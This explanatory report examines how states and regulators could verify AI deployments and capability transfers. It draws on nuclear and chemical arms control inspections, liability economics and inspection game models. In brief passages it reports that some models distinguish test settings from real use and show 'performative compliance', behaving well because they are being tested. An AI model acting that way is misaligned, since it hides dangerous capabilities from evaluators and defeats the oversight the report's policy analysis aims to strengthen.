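# Verifying AI deployments and capability transfers: checks agreed in advance and audits after the event

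## What is checked, when it is checked, and when the check is agreed

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule. In artificial intelligence (AI), the rule may concern a deployment, which puts an AI model to use, or a capability transfer, which passes on the means to build or run advanced AI. States and regulators can decide in advance how they will check either one, or they can examine it afterwards. Most attempts to build ambitious verification between rival states have concerned nuclear weapons (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*), and much of the evidence on how such arrangements work therefore comes from nuclear arms control.

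### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests for more than four years. Underground tests were the hard part because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so some tremors would have to be investigated on site. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three such inspections a year on its territory, while the United States wanted at least seven, according to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The treaty that the three governments signed that August banned tests in the air, in space and under water but not underground, which removed the need for on-site inspections, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

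*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgments about how much doubt each government would accept. The record mostly supports this, though the American number began with a technical basis. In 1960 Washington asked for about 20 inspections a year. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) traces that figure to a belief that inspecting roughly 30 percent of unidentified tremors would deter cheating; *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) gives the share as 20 percent. By August 1962 better data had cut the expected number of unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union to between 10 and 15 a year, counting those of magnitude 4.75 and above. Thirty percent of that is three to five inspections, which is close to the Soviet offer. This comparison makes the offer look slightly more adequate than it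 was, because Washington had by then dropped the 4.75 floor from its proposals, and a ban on smaller tests meant more ambiguous tremors. Even so, it is hard to justify a firm demand for seven inspections from the seismology.

Both sides changed the number of inspections they would accept, and sometimes moved further apart. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* dates the Soviet offer of three inspections to August 1960 and its withdrawal to November 1961. Late in 1962 Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, again offered two or three, partly because of a misunderstanding. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets came away believing that Washington would accept two to four inspections, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.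 Burr and Montford add that Kennedy would have considered six, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

The two sides never agreed on the annual number of inspections. They also disagreed over the size of the area that inspectors could search, who would sit on the teams, and which tremors would justify a visit. These terms mattered at least as much as the number. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton device in a New Mexico salt dome, in the Gnome test. Seismologists estimated from the recorded signals that the explosion was about 130 kilometres deep, when it was actually about 350 metres deep. Richards and Zavales point out that, under the criteria Moscow had proposed, that estimate would have classed the explosion as an earthquake, and the actual site would have been outside the area open to inspectors. Even a much larger quota would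 not have let them visit it.

Khrushchev also had a reason to dislike any number of inspections. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". When the final round of talks opened in July 1963, he refused all inspections.

### Two dates, four kinds of check

Suppose the negotiators had compromised on five inspections. The parties would have agreed the right to inspect before the ban took effect, but each inspection would have followed a suspicious tremor, so if the tremor was a bomb, the inspectors would have arrived after the violation.

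The date on which the parties agree on a right to check can vary independently of the date on which somebody makes the check, but the phrase "pre-agreed verification" tends to obscure this distinction.

| | Check made before the act | Check made after the act |
|---|---|---|
| **Right to check agreed in advance** | An approval that a treaty requires before a transfer | A post-shipment check that an export licence provides for |
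| **No right agreed in advance** | An ad hoc review before a release | An improvised inquiry after an incident |

The top left cell holds prior checks, meaning tests, reviews or approvals that somebody must complete before the activity may go ahead. Baker imagines one for AI, in which a few leading countries agree that certain high-risk training runs need advance approval from an independent safety auditor. The top right cell has at least as many examples. It includes the inspections of 1963, which were never set up, and those in the comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996. According to the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, the 1996 treaty obliges each party to permit on-site inspections. Inspectors would investigate events that remote sensors had already picked up. An export licence may also let officials visit a buyer months after delivery.

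Agreeing in advance to a check that takes place after the event is useful mainly because the parties do not then have to negotiate access while one of them stands accused. They can also install instruments and require record-keeping beforehand, so that there is something to examine. A treaty can easily lose the advantage of early agreement if a party can veto inspections. The Soviet Union at first wanted to be able to block individual inspections, whereas the United States wanted the fact-finding to be as automatic as possible. With a veto, the treaty would have promised inspections, but in practice the parties would have argued over each one after the tremor, as they would have without an advance agreement (the bottom right cell of the table).

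The voluntary halt in testing from 1958 to 1961 is a purer case of the bottom right. The three powers stopped testing while they talked, with no agreed control system. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 with its largest series yet. Early the next year, an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe studied that series and concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the halt. This research did not break a promise not to test, but nobody had a right to look for it, and the panel reached its conclusion after the tests it might have helped predict.

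Recent AI releases provide examples for the remaining cell. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated documents that year describing how they plan to manage such risks. These documents fall between the rows of the table. They set a procedure in advance, but most such commitments remain voluntary, and companies can generally change the ones they wrote themselves.

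### What there is to check in AI

AI developers make a model by training it on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve that output. Bengio and colleagues report that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then refines the model for particular uses. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a task is called inference. Training and inference both use computing power, or compute, and developers have recently made models considerably more capable by using more of it for inference.

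A model's weights are the finished product, and they fit on a storage device. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (an "open-weight" release), while others keep them private and let customers use the model only over a network.

AI systems can be deployed externally, to customers or the public, or internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. An internally deployed system may write the company's code or help design the next model, often with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than any customer would get. Users, researchers and journalists produce evidence about externally deployed systems without being asked, but internal deployment generates almost no such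 evidence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, describes internally deployed systems as those the research community understands least.

This complicates the table, whose columns assume a single act with a definite date, such as a nuclear test. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, so the same safety test can come before public release but well after internal use began. A rule that calls for a check "before deployment" therefore has to specify which deployment it means. Kwon and Casper argue that internal systems often have no natural checkpoint, because staff keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems without the fixed versions that customers demand. For such systems, a check made repeatedly or continuously during the activity may be the only kind that describes what is actually running.

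Capability transfers need a similar sorting, because four rather different things can move:

- **Chips** are physical goods. A seller ships them, a buyer installs them, and an official can in principle visit later and count them.
- **Weights** are data. A recipient can copy them at little cost, and a supplier who regrets the transfer has no reliable way to recall every copy.
- **Remote access** lets a user run a model, or rent chips, that stay in somebody else's building. The provider can keep logs and can cut the user off.
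- **Know-how** covers training methods and the skills of the people who apply them.

The boundaries between kinds of transfer are not firm. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains some of the stronger model's ability without holding its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A customer with only remote access may therefore gain a lasting capability. A late check is also worth more for chips than for weights, because an inspector who finds chips in the wrong place can at least demand their return, while finding weights in the wrong place does little more than reveal the loss.

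### From monitoring to enforcement

Writers often use the terms monitoring, verification, audit and enforcement loosely. Monitoring is gathering observations, for example with seismographs that record tremors, satellites that photograph sites, or software that logs what chips do. Verification also includes judging what those observations mean. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. An after-the-fact audit is a form of verification that examines records or systems once a deployment or transfer has happened, and it depends heavily on someone having kept the records. Enforcement is whatever the parties do about a violation. Scher and Thiergart exclude it from their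 study, which is a useful separation because a regime can be good at finding violations but unable to do anything about them.

Daley sketches a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China under which each country must declare in advance any training run above a compute threshold, the amount of computing power at which the agreement's duties begin. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keep tamper-evident records of chip use for monitoring. A joint secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and other evidence. If it finds a discrepancy, it requests managed access, an inspection under rules that let the host shield secrets unrelated to compliance. The two governments agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are, which might include closer inspection or a suspension of market access.

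Someone also has to decide how much confidence is enough, and technical evidence alone can't determine that. In the test-ban debate, Burr and Montford write, the American secretary of state Christian Herter would have accepted an imperfect system because it would still discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. Both had roughly the same seismological evidence. The 1963 treaty had no article on verification, but it included a form of enforcement in the right to withdraw on three months' notice. Each side relied on its national technical means, the monitoring tools that a state can use without the other's help.

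### Three questions for any such arrangement

A prior check requires a clear moment to make it and a test that reveals what the parties care about. AI makes both harder to get. Systems used internally may offer no clear moment for a check, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before deployment. Checking first also delays the benefits of a useful system, so the check has to be worth the delay.

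A late check still helps if it falls within the response window, which runs from the start of a violation until a response would no longer help. Daley argues that a regime which detects a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". Slow detection can also weaken an agreement before anyone has broken it. Baker argues that states expecting weak verification have less fear of being caught and more reason to cheat first, in case the other side does.

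Technology can change faster than the rules of a verification agreement. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground nuclear tests to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the proposed worldwide network. Governments did not agree the text of a comprehensive test ban until 1996. Advances in seismology made verification easier, but advances in AI can also make the rule itself less effective. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with less compute, a run under the agreed threshold may produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to prevent, even if every declaration is accurate.

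## When a check beforehand is worth its delay

A prior check delays every release, including the many that would have done no harm. An audit afterwards avoids this delay, but some of the damage may be permanent by then. In the 1980s, economists who study law examined a similar problem when they compared safety rules that apply before an accident with lawsuits that follow one.

### What lawsuits can do without an inspector

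Lawsuits can make firms careful without anyone inspecting them. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the simplest version of the argument. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident happens with probability *p(x)* and does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*. If the firm must pay for all the harm it causes, this total is also the firm's own expected cost, so it chooses that level of care. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if its care fell below a standard set by the court. This leads to the same level of care if the court sets the right standard and can observe what the firm did.

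In practice the incentive is often weaker than this. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares lawsuits with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, how likely the injurer is to escape a suit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that lawsuits are appropriate for the typical accident, while the state should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. An AI release comes out differently on each point.

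Lawsuits have the advantage over checks beforehand when a firm knows its own risks better than officials do, because the firm can then choose suitable precautions without being told how. This is partly true of AI developers. Their staff have the training data, the internal test results and the model itself long before an official sees any of them. But they know much less about what customers will do with the model, and a regulator that has tested several companies' models may know as much about that as they do. Lawsuits also depend on somebody noticing the harm, which makes them a poor fit for internal deployment. Shavell points out that they work well when victims naturally see how the harm came about, and less well when only an effort by the state would uncover it.

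The strongest reason to check dangerous AI releases in advance is probably that developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studies injurers whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do. A developer with assets of 100 loses the same 100 whether its model does harm of 100 or of 1,000, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger harm. A pathogen built with a model's help could do more damage than any company could pay for, and a small group that publishes open weights could pay for much less.

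When a firm might escape a suit, the textbook remedy is to raise the damages. If courts can trace only one harm in four to its source, they can award four times the harm, so that the firm's expected damages equal the harm it causes. But the firm must be able to pay the larger award, so the remedy fails for disasters that would bankrupt the firm even without the increase. Tracing is also hard in AI, where a criminal may have used a downloaded copy that several people had modified. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, who propose designing AI agents to obey the law, expect lawsuits to fall short where detection is difficult and legal immunities limit redress. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) summarises their proposal as requiring certification before deployment for high-risk uses, particularly in government, and lighter duties such as disclosure where full approval would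 be too onerous.

Running costs are one reason to wait until harm has occurred. Shavell (2012) argues that the negligence rule costs less to run because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm, while regulators usually assess compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong. Courts can therefore look at each case in more detail. But cases are expensive, and by several estimates the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For AI, whether checking beforehand is worth the expense depends on how many releases a rule covers. Testing the few most capable models each year costs little compared with the harm they might cause, but the same tests on every minor update would be hard to justify.

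A lawsuit follows harm, whereas an after-the-fact audit can be prompted by a set date or an anomaly, and so may find a dangerous system before it has hurt anyone. Agreements between governments are also harder to enforce because there is usually no court that can make a government pay damages, so the parties have to arrange another penalty themselves.

### Using both

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better. Regulators lack perfect information, and lawsuits deter firms too little when the firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than using either alone.

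Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reach a similar conclusion from a different weakness, which is that a firm does not know in advance how much care a court will require. In the working version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) explain that more care saves the firm money by making accidents rarer or smaller and by improving its odds in court if one happens. A firm that is nearly sure of the standard can almost eliminate its risk of liability with a little extra effort, so it tends to take too much care. When the standard is very uncertain, the same effort barely changes its odds in court.

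Suppose such a firm already takes the socially right amount of care and thinks a court has an even chance of finding it negligent. If it spends a little less on care, expected harm rises, but the firm expects to pay for only half of the increase. It therefore cuts back, unless doing so worsens its odds in court enough to make up the difference.

A legal minimum corrects this by ruling out the lower standards the firm was hoping for. In the model, raising the minimum always raises care, which helps if firms were taking too little but does harm if they were already taking too much. The best minimum is lower than the level of care society wants, because uncertainty about how the court will rule leads the firm to raise its care from the minimum to that level. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that the argument needed one further premise, which they call mild.

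Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of a technology with no settled standard of care. Advanced AI is a good candidate today. For ordinary harms, their result suggests combining a modest test before release with real exposure to lawsuits afterward, much as American law requires drug trials before sale and holds drug makers liable after it. They make an exception for harms where nobody could bring a successful suit, for instance because the harm is new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. Much of what governments fear from AI falls under this exception, where a modest test would not be enough because the rule set beforehand is the only safeguard.

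### How much of the harm can be undone

The following example shows how delay trades off against reversibility, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real system. Suppose a release is harmful with probability 0.02 and a harmful release does 1,000 units of damage, so the expected harm is 20 units. A prior check catches 60 percent of harmful releases, but its delay causes a loss of 5 units. An audit afterwards catches 90 percent and causes a loss of only 1 unit, but it averts only the share *r* of the harm that is still reversible when the audit finishes.

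The prior check averts 12 units of harm, for a net benefit of 7. The audit averts 18*r*, where *r* is the share of harm still reversible, for a net benefit of 18*r* − 1. The net benefits are equal when *r* = 8/18, so the prior check is better when less than about 44 percent of the harm is still reversible, even though it is less accurate and costs five times as much.

A regulator could also do both. If the audit catches 90 percent of the harmful releases that the prior check missed, the combination nets 6 + 7.2*r*.

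| Share of harm still reversible | Prior check alone | Audit alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 8.9 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 11.8 |

Doing both is best when *r* is between about 0.14 and 0.65. This range is probably too wide, since whatever fooled the test may also fool the auditor.

*r* depends heavily on how a developer deploys its model. Withdrawing remote access stops further harm but doesn't undo what a user has already learned or built. For published weights, *r* may be close to zero. A developer can therefore qualify for a lighter check beforehand by releasing the model through remote access first and publishing the weights later, if at all.

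The chance of harm also matters. With these figures, a prior check is worth its delay only for classes of products in which more than about 0.8 percent of releases would be harmful.

### How likely detection has to be

So far we have assumed a fixed 2 percent chance of harm. But a company or government that gains from breaking a rule will adjust its behavior to the checks. Mathematicians model this with the inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources faces a party that may cheat.

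Suppose a party gains *g* from cheating undetected, loses *b* if caught, and gets zero from obeying the rule. If the inspector detects cheating with probability *p*, cheating yields (1 − *p*)*g* − *pb* on average, which is zero or less when *p* is at least *g*/(*g* + *b*). The same threshold follows from the general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016). With *g* = 10 and *b* = 40, the inspector needs at least a 20 percent chance of detecting cheating. Audits that find 90 percent of violations in the cases they examine would then have to cover about 22 percent of cases, chosen at random.

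Late detection raises the threshold by shrinking *b*. If the violator has already copied the weights or used its lead by the time the inspector arrives, it may lose only 10 from the penalty, and the inspector then needs a 50 percent chance of detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a response window that shrinks during a pause in AI development. As the window shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. A shortage of assets also raises the threshold. If a firm has only 5 to lose, the inspector needs a 67 percent chance of detection.

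Some violations benefit the violator more the longer they stay hidden. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) treats a case in which the inspector is certain to find the violation eventually. The violator gains *d* for each unit of time until then and loses *b* on detection, so cheating leaves the violator worse off if the expected time to detection is shorter than *b*/*d*. If the gain is 10 a month and the loss is 40, the expected time to detection has to be less than four months.

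These formulas are less precise than they look, because *g* and *b* are political quantities. Avenhaus and Krieger say that in many applications inspectors can estimate them only very roughly or not at all. They describe a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, over applying one detection probability to states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett complained that officials wanted "a technical solution of a political problem". The same complaint would apply to a single audit rate for AI companies, since a company about to run out of money may gain far more from an unsafe release than an established company would.

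### Why an inspector gains from being bound

The inspector in this game cannot credibly promise to inspect. If it expects everyone to obey, inspecting wastes money, so it would rather not. The inspected party can work this out, and cheats. If the inspector expects cheating, it inspects, and cheating is no longer worthwhile. Neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so in equilibrium both choose at random, and some cheating continues.

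*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes a solution called leadership, in which the inspector announces its strategy and commits to it. Suppose that, in the example above, the inspector loses 1 for each inspection, 50 for each violation it catches and 100 for each one it misses. Without commitment, it inspects 20 percent of the time and the other party cheats 2 percent of the time, which gives the inspector an average loss of 2. If the inspector instead commits to a rate just above 20 percent, the other party does better by obeying, and the inspector's average loss falls to about 0.2. The inspection rate is almost the same as before, and the whole improvement comes from the inspector no longer being able to skip inspections when all seems well.

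The inspector announces the rate of inspections but keeps the dates random. A fixed quota, like the annual ones in the test-ban talks, is weaker because the inspected party can track how many inspections are left. Von Stengel shows that even when the inspector commits to a plan in advance, the inspected party obeys only as long as inspections remain. With two periods, one inspection, and the same gain of 10 and loss of 40, the inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability one sixth. The other party can still expect to gain about 1.7 by waiting, then violating in the second period if the inspection has been used. A regulator that promised two audits of an AI company a year and used both by June would have the same problem for the rest of the year.

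This is a good argument for agreeing on checks in advance, but not for doing them before release rather than after. A binding commitment to random audits after release would work the same way, as long as the penalty would still harm a violator when the audit ends.

### Objections to checking first

The obvious objection to a prior check is delay. In the worked example, the check stops being worthwhile once the loss from delay exceeds 12, and the loss might be much higher for a system that speeds up medical research. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) partly answer this objection in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, arguing that safety standards set in advance can encourage activity. Courts make mistakes, so firms face unpredictable lawsuits, which discourage them from entering a market or innovating. Standards can reduce that risk, but only if passing the check protects the firm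 in court, either completely or through smaller penalties. Kolstad and colleagues assume the protection is incomplete, and rely on the remaining fear of lawsuits to raise care above the minimum. For AI, full protection seems unwise while the tests are immature, because it would give developers little reason to look for dangers the tests don't cover.

False alarms can do more harm than delay. Suppose the prior check in the example also stops 5 percent of harmless releases by mistake. That is 4.9 percent of all releases, so if each mistaken stop causes a loss of about 143, the whole net benefit of 7 disappears. A quick retest would reduce the loss from each mistake. Audits also produce false alarms, which can be serious between states. Avenhaus and Krieger note that false alarms in nuclear safeguards harm both the inspector and the inspected party. They argue for weighing those consequences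 explicitly when choosing the false-alarm rate, instead of fixing it by convention as a medical researcher might.

Prior checks may also entrench large companies. A delay that costs 5 hardly matters to a release worth 1,000, but it makes one worth 4 unprofitable. Large developers also have the expertise that regulators need to write the tests, and may steer them towards tests that their own models pass. Kolstad and colleagues do not consider this influence, since they assume a minimum standard that everyone knows and that the state enforces with certainty. Exempting small, low-risk releases addresses the cost, but limiting the influence requires somebody other than the developers who can design and run the tests. Audits need the same independence, so the objection is stronger against prior checks mainly because they let officials keep a competitor out of the market.

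Finally, a prior check can miss dangers that appear only in use, and a system may behave well because it is being tested, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". In the example, a check that catches fewer than 25 percent of harmful releases isn't worth its delay. One that catches 40 percent has a net benefit of 3, which is better than the audit's only if less than about 22 percent of the harm is reversible. For a model served remotely, a weak test is therefore a reason to rely more on audits. For published weights, where an audit can recover almost nothing, the developer would do better to wait for a stronger test or keep the weights private.

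## Declarations, inspections and their triggers in arms control treaties

Governments have to negotiate the access that the inspection game takes for granted. They must agree which places inspectors may enter, how much warning the host gets, what it may cover up and who decides what the findings mean. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, treaties between Washington and Moscow since the 1980s have required both sides to exchange data and notify each other of changes, with on-site inspections to confirm the information. Some multilateral treaties also let a party demand an inspection when it suspects cheating. If the evidence points to a violation, somebody has to judge it and the parties have to respond.

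### Declaring what exists and where it is

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text (U.S. Department of State, *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, 1987) starts from a baseline declaration that lists each side's missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, base by base, with coordinates and site diagrams. The declared totals were 859 American missiles and 1,752 Soviet ones. Each side had to update the data when the treaty took effect and every six months after that.

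Nobody could search the whole Soviet Union for a missile missing from the list, so the treaty also restricted where missiles could be. They had to stay in declared areas or facilities, or be in transit between them. A journey could last no more than 25 days, and the owner had to report it within 48 hours of its end. The report had to give at least one location for every four days of travel. A satellite photograph of a single missile anywhere else was therefore evidence of a violation, even if the Americans did not know how many missiles the Soviets had in total. A register of large AI computing clusters could work in the same way, since an unregistered cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for.

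Declarations of nuclear material work more like bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting material from civilian plants to make them. Each country declares its material, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

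Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of material, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 550 kilograms left. If inspectors measure 546, 4 kilograms are unaccounted for. That would be unremarkable if the standard error of the measurements were 3 kilograms, but alarming if it were 1. Inspectors can't distinguish theft from measurement error without an estimate of that error, and a plant with poor instruments can lose more material before they have grounds to object.

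Inspectors rely on seals and cameras between visits. An intact seal gives them good reason to believe that nobody has opened a container, so they don't have to measure everything inside again. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the agency's work at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities.

Accounts cover only what a country has declared. Baker finds that the IAEA's older system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and that Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which a country can add to its basic agreement and which makes investigating a suspect site much easier politically. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system, or under the strongest American-Soviet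 treaties and test-ban monitoring. The record is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and an undetected violation would not appear in it.

### Routine inspections and resident inspectors

Between days 30 and 90 of the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit the declared missile bases and compare the baseline with what was there. After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

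Under the treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, an inspection team named the site it wanted to see only after landing in the country. The host then had nine hours to get the team there. The team, of up to ten people, had 24 hours to inspect, with a possible extension of eight hours. Inspectors could choose only sites that the other side had declared, including closed ones. Each government relied on its national technical means to monitor anywhere else, and the treaty banned interfering with these means or hiding things from them.

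The INF Treaty gave the United States the right to keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, in the Urals, for as long as 13 years. The factory assembled a permitted missile with a stage that looked from the outside like a stage of the banned SS-20, so a short visit every few months could easily have missed a banned missile leaving the plant. The Soviet Union had the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing missile. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how Soviet inspectors arrived there in June 1988 and checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile.

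The test of length was clever because it revealed little else. Inspectors could not open a container too small to hold a missile, and they could examine the banned missiles only from the outside. They could not use their own cameras at the bases. The host's escort took photographs at their request, on film that produced instant duplicate prints. Each side kept a copy, so the host knew exactly which pictures the inspectors had taken home.

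By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated 2,692 missiles. International Information Programs, a U.S. government service, counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, including 80 Soviet cruise missiles of a type that never entered service.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, kept most of this system but not the resident inspectors. The two countries shared a database that they updated every six months, and each could make 18 inspections a year. Ten of these were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. Inspectors could choose one missile at such a base and count its warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only non-deployed systems. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty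 Year Two* shows that by October of that year the United States had used 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia 12.

START I, the predecessor of New START, had allowed 28 such inspections a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* argues that New START's lower number made little difference to verification, because one Type One inspection covered what had previously taken two and Russia had fewer sites left to inspect. The number of inspections is therefore a poor basis for comparing treaties, as it was in the test-ban talks.

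### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention has applied since 1997, and almost every country has joined. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes routine visits to declared plants, and the treaty has a challenge procedure for suspicions about anywhere else. A state with doubts can first ask another state for an explanation, which is due within ten days, or go straight to a challenge inspection. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member may demand a challenge inspection at any place under another member's control, and the other member has no right to refuse.

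The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three quarters of all members must vote to stop it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Under the comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996, by contrast, an on-site inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members vote for it. A government with many friendly governments and neutral trading partners on the council could probably prevent an inspection under the test-ban treaty's rule, but hardly ever under the OPCW's.

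The deadlines in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* leave the host a good deal of time, although they look strict.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Host learns which site inspectors want to see | At least 12 hours before they land |
| Host begins recording vehicles that leave the site | Within 12 hours of landing |
| Host brings inspectors to the site | Within 36 hours of landing |
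| The two sides settle a disputed boundary | Within 72 hours of reaching the site |
| Host lets inspectors inside | Within 108 hours of landing |
| Inspectors finish | After 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host given the minimum notice can keep inspectors out for up to five days after learning which site they want to inspect. Vehicles can leave unrecorded for the first 24 hours. Even after that, inspectors have no right to search people or their private cars. These gaps matter less for chemical weapons than they would for AI, because a production line is hard to move and chemicals leave traces in walls and soil. Inspectors can also take samples at the site's boundary while they wait. A data centre's operator could delete a model in minutes, and an employee could carry out a copy of the weights in a pocket.

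Once the inspectors are inside, the host can limit what they see under a procedure called managed access. It can cover equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether a listed chemical or its breakdown products are present. It can have the inspectors pick a given number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden does not breach the treaty, for example by letting an inspector look through a doorway or by lifting part of a cover.

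### Judging a violation and responding to it

Inspectors under the convention report their factual findings and how much access the host gave them. They must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a draft final report within 20 days of the inspection. The Executive Council then considers whether a violation has occurred, what to do about it, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. An accuser found to have abused that right may have to pay some of the cost.

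The INF Treaty set up a commission in which the two governments could discuss complaints, but no body could settle a dispute if they disagreed. The only response the treaty provided for was withdrawal on six months' notice. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspection rights had already expired, 13 years after it took effect, so the United States could not use them to check a suspect site. They would not have covered an undeclared site anyway. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave and gave formal notice the following February. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, five years after the public accusation. American intelligence had found a violation,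 but withdrawal ended the ban for both countries and left Russia with the missile.

Inspections under New START ended nearly six years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia stopped them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but still agreed in February 2021 to extend the treaty by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). In August 2022, while the two governments were discussing a restart, Russia withdrew its sites from inspection, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty but promised to respect its numerical limits. Russia stopped sending the data and most notifications, and the United States withheld its own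 in return.

This shows that routine inspections can still depend on politics. Neither side had to accuse the other of anything to use its inspection quota, but the host still had to let the inspectors' plane land. Equipment that reports remotely would have kept working through the pandemic. A government could still have switched it off, but the other side would at least have learned something from the shutdown.

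### Counting who inspects whom

The cases above are the famous ones. Researchers at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament have coded the verification provisions of a larger set of treaties from 1959 to 2015. In April 2026 the centre held a two-day research sprint at which about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students used its data to look for lessons for AI. The resulting write-ups are quick, exploratory work, and they differ even on the size of the dataset. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues count the same 99 in 33 treaties.

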